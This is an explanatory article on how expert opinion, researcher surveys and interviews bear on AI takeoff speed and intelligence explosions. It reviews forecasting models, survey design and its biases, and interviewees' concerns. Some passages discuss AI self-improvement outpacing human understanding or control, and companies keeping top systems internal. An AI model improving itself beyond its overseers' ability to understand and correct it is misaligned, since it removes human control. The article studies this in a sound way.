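# Prominent Voices and Researcher Surveys as Evidence about AI Takeoff Speed

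## What takeoff speed means and what expert opinion can show

AI takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Forecasters usually express it as the number of months, years or decades between that point and AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly everything. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff in which AI systems, by working on their own successors, make years of progress in months or less.

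Nobody has yet seen a complete takeoff. Researchers have modeled one mathematically, but the models depend on poorly measured quantities, so much of the public argument rests on what experts expect. Their expectations come from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, and interviews with famous scientists and company heads. The answers differ widely, partly because these people disagree and partly because they have answered different questions.

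### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

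"Unquestionably" is too strong. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition, with the first system building a second and the second building a third. The 1965 premises don't specify how long each round takes or how much it gains. Suppose every machine improves on its maker by half as much as its maker improved on the machine before. The gains then add up to a finite total, and progress levels off. The argument for a fast takeoff therefore needs a further claim about rates, and experts now disagree about that claim.

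Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the repeated process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. Press usage also varies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term in May to AI that was only helping to speed up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Scientific American, reporting on a statement Anthropic made in June, reserved it for AI that can design and build its successors "with little human input". People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

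The modern version of the argument requires only a machine that is good at AI research, not one that beats humans at everything. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, while better chips take years to manufacture. They estimate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

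But discoveries get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Experiments also need computing power, and adding a million researchers does not add any. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the outcome as depending on whether the growing workforce outweighs these diminishing returns, with limited computing power and months-long training runs as further obstacles. Economists express this balance as a single number, and progress keeps speeding up if it is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which favours an explosion, but in two of the three the range of plausible values extends below 1. The data are compatible with either outcome, which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

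### Timelines are a separate question

A timeline forecasts when AI will reach some level of capability, not how quickly it will improve after that. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, might both expect AI to take over AI research in 2029, but Ana expects superintelligence, or vastly superhuman AI, three months later, while Ben expects it fifteen years later, in 2044. A survey that asked only when AI will automate research would record the same answer from both. A third forecaster, Chloe, expects automation in 2040 and superintelligence three months later. She expects superintelligence four years before Ben does, even though she expects automation eleven years later than he does, so the date a forecaster gives for superintelligence is not enough to determine their view of takeoff speed either.

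Real forecasters disagree by about this much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, describes a "persistent bottleneck" camp that expects a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. At the other end, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and gives a median estimate of about one year from then to superintelligence. But its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, which includes both Ana's and Ben's forecasts.

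The AI Futures Project fixed the start date, which is the cleanest way to isolate takeoff. Eight months later, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the median date for full automation of coding by three to five years. This changed the timeline, which is separate from the takeoff forecast. For takeoff, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within one year and a 60% chance that it follows within three.

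News reports rarely distinguish claims about timelines from claims about takeoff. The Axios article had "Intelligence explosion" in its headline, but the number it reported was a timeline estimate from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Ben could accept that estimate without changing any of his views. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes both kinds of claim. He predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (a timeline), and that automated research will then produce so much progress in one year that superintelligence follows by 2030 (a takeoff).

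People who expect a slow takeoff also tend to have long timelines. Someone who expects shortages of computing power to hamper automated research probably also expects them to delay its arrival. A person's timeline is therefore only weak evidence of their view of takeoff.

### How people measure a takeoff

Even forecasters who are clearly discussing takeoff measure its speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic measure in a 2014 book, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic one in 2018. Others come from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, an essay by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a small forecasting exercise that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute.

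| Yardstick | What the forecaster estimates | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to superintelligence | Calendar time from human-level AI to AI vastly better than humans | Bostrom |
| Economic output | Whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano |
| Share of tasks | Time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | Open Philanthropy |
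| Pace of technology | Years of progress in fields such as batteries and robotics, at the old human pace, per calendar year | Planned Obsolescence |
| Research multiplier | Weeks of AI software progress, at the pace without AI help, per calendar week | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Effective compute | Whether some two-year period before 2029 matches the growth of 2018 to 2024 | METR |

The large surveys of AI researchers add another threshold, a tenfold speed-up of technological progress.

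A forecast of how much faster AI research will go mostly can't be converted into a forecast of how long takeoff will last, because that also depends on how much research remains before superintelligence. Chan and colleagues calculate that, on the central estimates and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation. What is now a year's worth of progress would then take five weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human researchers working without AI help would need about 4 years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach one far beyond any human, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. Adding these medians is crude, but it gives 118 years of work, which would take nearly 12 years at a steady tenfold pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves forecast about one year because they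 expect the multiplier to climb into the thousands. The short end of their ranges adds up to roughly six years of human work, which would take about seven months instead of twelve years at the same tenfold pace.

Two rates can also differ in what they count. The research multiplier covers only software, while effective compute, METR's measure, combines better algorithms with the amount of computing power used in training. Suppose algorithms and computing power had each supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and then AI tripled the pace of software progress while spending on chips stalled. The research multiplier would be three, but effective compute would be growing only one and a half times as fast as before. A forecaster who foresaw all of this would have to answer "no" to a question about a threefold acceleration in effective compute.

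Takeoff speed also depends on whether it is measured inside AI companies or in the wider world. Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities could rise rapidly inside companies while the economy barely changes, which would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition but not yet a takeoff by Christiano's. In the fast view that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, physical technology hardly improves during the months when AI becomes superhuman, and only afterwards leaps ahead by centuries.

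The word "slow" is especially confusing because writers use it for very different speeds. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. In Christiano's, the economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before growing even faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, but someone who reads that he defended "slow takeoff" in 2018 might think he is a sceptic.

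People also define the start and end of takeoff differently. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of human-level AI in mind. This earlier starting point makes their takeoff look longer than it would under a stricter definition. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, while the AI Futures Project treats that as an earlier milestone and reserves the word for AI far beyond it.

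The definition of an intelligence explosion varies too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, described it as a process in which each AI builds a better one faster than the last time, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". But exponential growth can proceed at a steady rate, and whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A researcher could therefore accept "exponential growth" and still reject the idea that years of progress will happen in a few months.

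### Representing opinion and being right

Even when experts answer a clear question about takeoff, their answers may not represent what experts in general believe, and those beliefs may not be likely to be true. How representative the answers are depends on who was sampled. The usual danger is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some members of a group are more likely to be included than others. How likely the beliefs are to be true depends on how much the experts know and how good their judgment is, and better sampling doesn't improve either.

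Surveys of AI researchers can record opinion accurately and still forecast poorly. Respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 2047. In the survey a year earlier it was 2060, according to Sarma and colleagues. Both surveys may have recorded opinion accurately at the time, but whatever the true date turns out to be, at least one of these estimates is off by more than six years.

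Forecasts that don't represent the field can also hold up well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. They were outliers, so quoting them as representative of the field would have been misleading. Yet the AI Futures Project judges that their forecasts have held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. That judgment calls for some caution, because the group expects powerful AI soon and picked its examples in hindsight. A third pioneer on its list, Hans Moravec, had predicted 2010. I. J. Good was even further off. According to the website Superintelligence Record, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century. His mistake about timing doesn't affect his argument about takeoff.

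Forecasts from an unrepresentative group can still be useful if someone checks them. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at 421 people who had made predictions about AI progress in 2025. Most had joined through a newsletter and posts on X, and most were fairly junior. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. That figure should not be reported as the opinion of AI researchers, but the group's forecasts for 2025 could be checked by the end of that year, decades sooner than a forecast for 2047.

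Sarma and colleagues complain that the whole field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge anyone's calibration. The problem is worse for takeoff speed, because that question can be resolved only once. After a workshop in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that new data on automated research might not resolve the dispute, because the rival views start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

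### Who counts as an expert

Several kinds of people could be called experts on takeoff speed, and they know different things. Academic AI scientists know how research proceeds and where it gets stuck, though many have given little thought to forecasting. Company insiders see unreleased systems and internal measurements of how much AI speeds up their work, but they also have reasons to overstate its contribution. Economists have studied how research effort turns into progress in chips, farming and drugs, and they know diminishing returns well. Superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, have shown good judgment on other subjects, but most have no special knowledge of this one.

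The answer depends on which group is consulted. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project compared timelines from several groups. It put academics at 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined the milestone; forecasting platforms at about 2030; and the most bullish companies at 2027 or 2028. A paper's authors are a selected group too. The paper by Chan and colleagues has twenty-two, including the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, an economist, a philosopher, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their expertise is broad, but people who think the whole idea far-fetched had little reason to sign.

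The most direct comparison of views on takeoff itself is an exercise by METR, which put the same questions to eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The specialists gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. With so few people, these numbers could easily have come out differently. METR also says its specialists, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, do not represent AI experts in general.

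When asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the specialists' estimate barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the apparent disagreement about takeoff therefore seems to have been about timelines. The groups stayed far apart on the consequences, even when supposing a tenfold acceleration. The specialists' median was above 18% for every extreme event, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for all of them.

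## Large surveys of AI researchers

METR put its questions to eighteen people, far too few to show what AI researchers in general expect of a takeoff. The main evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that researcher Katja Grace has led since 2016. In each round, Grace and a small team email people who have recently published at leading AI venues and ask a random share of respondents about an intelligence explosion.

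The latest round with published results took place in October 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years. So the typical respondent took a fast takeoff seriously but did not expect one.

### Recruitment and design

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its newest answers are from 2023.

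For the 2023 round, the survey team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people contacted, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round was smaller, with 738 respondents (a 17% response rate) from a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 2016 round also drew on those two conferences.

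The choice of venues determines whose opinions the survey can represent. Everyone on the list had recently published in a top venue, so they know how current AI research works, but the median respondent had spent only five years in their main area of AI. The list left out company researchers who don't publish, as well as most economists and forecasters.

The team tried to attract people with no special interest in the future of AI. They offered $50, or the same amount to charity, to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks or an intelligence explosion. Recipients could still recognise the organisers' names or follow links to earlier rounds, but most of them probably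 opened the survey without knowing what it contained.

The survey covers too many topics to ask every respondent about all of them, so most questions went to a random subset. The HLMI forecast rests on 1,714 answers, while each question about an intelligence explosion drew only about 300. Because they were chosen at random, those 300 should resemble the respondents as a whole, but citing the total of 2,778 for a takeoff figure overstates the sample about ninefold.

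The survey's 2047 date for HLMI is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers to show how that person's probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. If one person gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 and another gives 10%, their average for that year is 50%, even though neither thinks the chance is close to 50%. The takeoff results are plain medians.

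### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

Each respondent in this part of the survey got one of three questions. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey series, gives their wording on its results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The first question presented an argument that once AI does almost all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general, including AI itself, and that in under five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. Respondents then chose one of five ranges for the probability that the argument is broadly correct.

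| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median falls in the "about even" range, but the answers lean towards doubt. 47% of respondents put the argument's probability at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%. With 299 answers, chance alone could shift these percentages by five or six points, and the median would have dropped to "unlikely" if 51% of respondents, instead of 47%, had answered 40% or lower.

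The word "could" also makes the result hard to interpret. A researcher who thinks the loop could have this effect, but probably won't, might still call the argument broadly correct. Another who accepts the loop and objects only to the five-year limit would have to give a low number. The figures measure support for an argument, which is not quite the same as the probability of an explosion.

For the second question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)". The median estimate from 298 answers was 20% for within two years and 80% for within thirty years.

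These figures fit the answers to the first question reasonably well, even though different people answered it. If the chance were the same every year, 20% over two years would grow to about 43% over five, which is just inside the "about even" range. By year thirty it would reach 96%, well above the 80% that respondents gave, so they seem to have given more weight to the possibility that the speed-up never happens.

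The third question was about superintelligence, or machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". Across 282 answers, the median probability of superintelligence was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. This question is the closest match to Bostrom's measure of takeoff, the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A straight line between the two medians reaches 50% about twenty-four years after HLMI. This estimate is rough because nobody gave a probability for any date in between, but it suggests that the typical respondent expected a takeoff lasting decades, which Bostrom would call slow.

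Even this may overstate how soon respondents expected superintelligence. A note in the question defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Machines that matched human experts at a thousandth of the cost would therefore count, and cheaper chips might make that possible with no gain in intelligence.

On the other hand, the second and third questions both cover a period that starts late. In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, acceleration begins when AI can do AI research, which could happen years before machines can do every task that people do. Much of the takeoff might then be over before HLMI arrived, and a question about the following two years would miss it.

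It isn't clear that respondents pictured events in that order. When Grace and colleagues asked about particular occupations, the combined forecast put the full automation of AI researchers later than HLMI. That makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but the survey is a poor guide to whether researchers expect AI research to be among the first or last jobs that AI takes over.

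Another set of answers bears on the dispute over whether extra research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. The team asked respondents to estimate how much progress AI would have lost if only half as much of some input had gone into it over the past decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that respondents thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most. They thought halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have had the least effect.

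Automated researchers would supply effort and algorithms but not chips, so this is some evidence against an intelligence explosion. It doesn't deserve much weight, though.

Respondents thought every input had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question, because so many answered exactly 0% or 100%. The effect of halving the number of researchers is also weak evidence about the effect of multiplying it a thousandfold.

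### Stability since 2016

The team has asked the three explosion questions in almost the same words in every round. Grace and colleagues list the medians side by side, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Tenfold speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
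| Tenfold speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Only one of the five medians changed in seven years, and it moved by ten points. The date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance also barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but it jumped to 2047 in the 2023 round, the first after the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers now expected HLMI thirteen years sooner but had not changed their view of what would happen next, which is good evidence that they treat timelines and takeoff as separate matters.

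Part of the stability may come from respondents' preference for round numbers, which can keep a median at 10% or 20% while many individual answers change. The first question is even coarser, because its median could move from 41% to 60% and stay in the same range. The data rule out a large swing in opinion before October 2023, but not a modest one.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, and 17% said the opposite. Although most had seen progress accelerate while humans did the research, the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI.

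### How wording changes the answers

The survey's most awkward result is the gap between its forecasts for two similar milestones. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", which requires the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, sixty-nine years later. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

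Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Working through concrete jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or ignored the instruction to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt.

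How respondents pictured HLMI matters for takeoff because two of the explosion questions start from HLMI. Someone who pictured something like a very capable chatbot would think much more work remained before superintelligence than someone who pictured machines that could replace every surgeon and electrician. Their answers to the takeoff questions could differ by decades even if they agreed on how fast AI would improve.

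The format of the question also affects the dates. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The widely reported 2047 date combines the two, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

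For takeoff, respondents saw only the second format, giving probabilities for two and thirty years after HLMI. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over. If it does, asking "how many years after HLMI until a 50% chance of superintelligence?" would have produced forecasts of a faster takeoff from the same researchers. Given how far the HLMI date moved, the difference could be many years.

### Who did not reply

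Despite the payment, 85% of the people with working addresses did not answer. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results suffer from non-response bias, which in principle could be very large. In the first explosion question, 29% of respondents thought the argument was more than 60% likely to be correct. If everyone had replied, the share could have been anywhere from 4%, if none of the others agreed, to 89%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic, but ruling them out requires some evidence about the people who did not answer.

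Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

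Imbalances of this size can't distort the results much by themselves. Suppose 20% of invitees had over 1,000 citations, and their answers on takeoff averaged 20 percentage points lower than everyone else's. Their lower response rate would reduce their share of the sample to about 14%, which would raise the survey's average by just over one point.

People whose opinions affected whether they answered are a bigger worry, because public records don't show who they are. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. But only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them could be safety researchers. Grace has also met a few researchers who refuse to take part on principle. In a later round, the team gave non-respondents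 a link to explain why they hadn't answered. Twelve people used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

### Do eminent researchers answer differently?

The shortage of highly cited authors would matter more if they held unusual views. Grace and colleagues provide two comparisons by citation count, though neither concerns takeoff. They found no significant effect of citations on predicted dates for HLMI, but they had only 229 people to divide into four groups and could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also asked about the chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Among all respondents, 58% put it at 5% or more, as did 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000.

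An older survey does bear on takeoff speed. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They set a lower bar for HLMI, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. The table gives each group's median estimates.

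| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Hundred most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
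| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The most-cited authors expected the slowest takeoff, but only 29 of them replied, so the difference between their thirty-year figure of 50% and the Greek association's 55% is not meaningful. They differed much more from the people at the general intelligence conferences, who had chosen to attend meetings about building human-level AI, replied at the highest rate, and supplied 42% of all the answers. Those answers pulled the combined thirty-year figure up to 75%, well above the median in each of the other three groups.

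A fame effect this small would not change the overall findings of the later surveys. The most-cited authors' medians of 5% and 50% are close to the 10% and 60% that ordinary conference authors gave in 2023. But many of today's most-cited researchers became prominent after 2013, so this is weak evidence about what eminent people think now.

### The critics' case

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out the best-known objections to the 2023 round. It mainly criticizes the questions about human extinction, which critics say promote the idea they are meant to measure. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The article also links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI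 as a threat to humanity.

Grace replies that people who objected to the questions had little chance to skew the results by quitting. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, and at least 90% of those who saw each ordinary question answered it. Roughly 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines gave the same median probability of extinction as the whole group, 5%, which is strong evidence against the charge that worried people produced the headline result.

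It is a weaker answer to the charge about framing, because framing affects everyone who replies. The first explosion question has a similar problem. It gave respondents an argument for an explosion but no counterargument, such as the point that discoveries get harder to find. Some who had never considered the matter may have picked "about even chance" because they didn't know. The median would then look like a considered judgment even though it largely reflected respondents' lack of an opinion.

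The other two questions ask people to assume that HLMI will exist, which critics can also object to. This assumption helps measure takeoff because it separates the speed of progress after HLMI from doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive. But it also makes the 10% figure conditional on HLMI existing. The figure is not the chance of a sudden leap to superintelligence in a particular decade, and the overall chance is lower for anyone who doubts that HLMI is possible.

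Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the research. Grace argues that the team has little reason to please anyone because such funding is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. More reassuringly, Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so others can check the calculations.

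Some critics say that nobody, expert or not, has a sound basis for forecasts like these. Grace concedes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a reason to consult researchers, but it doesn't make their 10% or 60% figures accurate. Nobody can yet check those figures the way they can check the survey's forecasts for specific tasks.

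A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as very different from the account that emphasizes extinction. The two results are compatible because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. People answer an open question with what is already on their minds, but they give a probability after someone else has raised the subject. Grace puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 round.

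### More recent surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whom the organisers invited, how many people declined, or whether anyone gave a forecast about self-improvement. The figure also measures a policy preference, which a researcher might hold because they expect an intelligence explosion, or because they worry about jobs, weapons or misinformation and expect no explosion.

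Opinion may well have changed since the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but comparing this result with that one can't establish a trend because the questions differed. In 2023, 35% of 675 respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. That question was about the pace of AI progress worldwide over five years, and stopping was not among the options.

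Grace ran another round of the Expert Survey in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon". Until they appear, the series' newest figures on takeoff are from October 2023, more than three years ago, when ChatGPT had been available for less than a year. Anyone who quotes them as AI researchers' current view is assuming that opinion on takeoff has stayed as steady since 2023 as it did in the previous seven years.

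## Interviews with researchers at AI companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews are more recent than the large surveys and give many of the reasons for researchers' views, which the surveys don't, but they cover far fewer people.

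Most participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most serious risks from AI. They disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and company researchers tended to see fewer obstacles than academics did.

### Participants and questions

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on AI-assisted research and intelligence explosions, and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The interviewers had asked those participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

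The professional contacts came from MATS, a training programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI governance, security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). MATS also funded the study, listed on its website as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. People in that network probably take an intelligence explosion more seriously than most AI researchers do.

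Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Five of the academics were PhD students and only three were professors, so a comparison of companies with universities here is partly a comparison of professional researchers with students.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions, with room for follow-ups. The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and regulations might follow. Participants said whether they expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted. The interviewers did not ask how many months or years a takeoff would last, so the study has no figure to compare with the surveys' 10% and 60%.

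The interviewers also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to anyone who hadn't. Participants therefore had a vivid example of a fast takeoff in mind before the question about an explosion. Field and colleagues also give a second, much stronger definition, which replaces "exponential growth" with "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension".

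### Where predictions agreed

Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants' reason was that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it.

Ranking a risk as severe is different from expecting a fast takeoff. Of the 25 participants, 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, usually because of technical limits. At least 11 of those 16 must also have ranked the risk as severe, which a news report would miss if it quoted only the number who gave that ranking.

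Participants also broadly agreed on the route to automation. Seventeen described AI that starts as a coding tool, takes over parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects by itself.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company. Counting every mixed answer as internal use would bring the total to 16, one fewer than the abstract reports.

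Participants who expected secrecy argued that selling its best research system would help a company's competitors and take up chips it could use for experiments. On the other side, participants in ten interviews pointed out that companies need revenue and investors. If companies do keep their best systems secret, people outside them may learn about a takeoff only after it is well under way.

### Where they diverged

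Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. In a follow-up article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) says the main dispute is over the word "recursive". Interviewees accepted that AI can help improve AI, but disagreed about whether each improvement would make the next one come faster.

Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought judging ideas was the difficult part, since AI can easily produce many. One PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the best ideas in advance, which makes that skill hard to teach a model. If AI can run experiments but can't choose them well, a million automated researchers might use most of their computing power on experiments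 that produce nothing useful.

Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others saw it as a barrier to explosive growth.

Of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the path to automation, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, while the rest saw major obstacles. This disagreement is mostly about timelines rather than takeoff speed.

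### The divide between companies and universities

Most of the current company researchers saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more divided, and several expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea that someone would suddenly get self-improvement to work.

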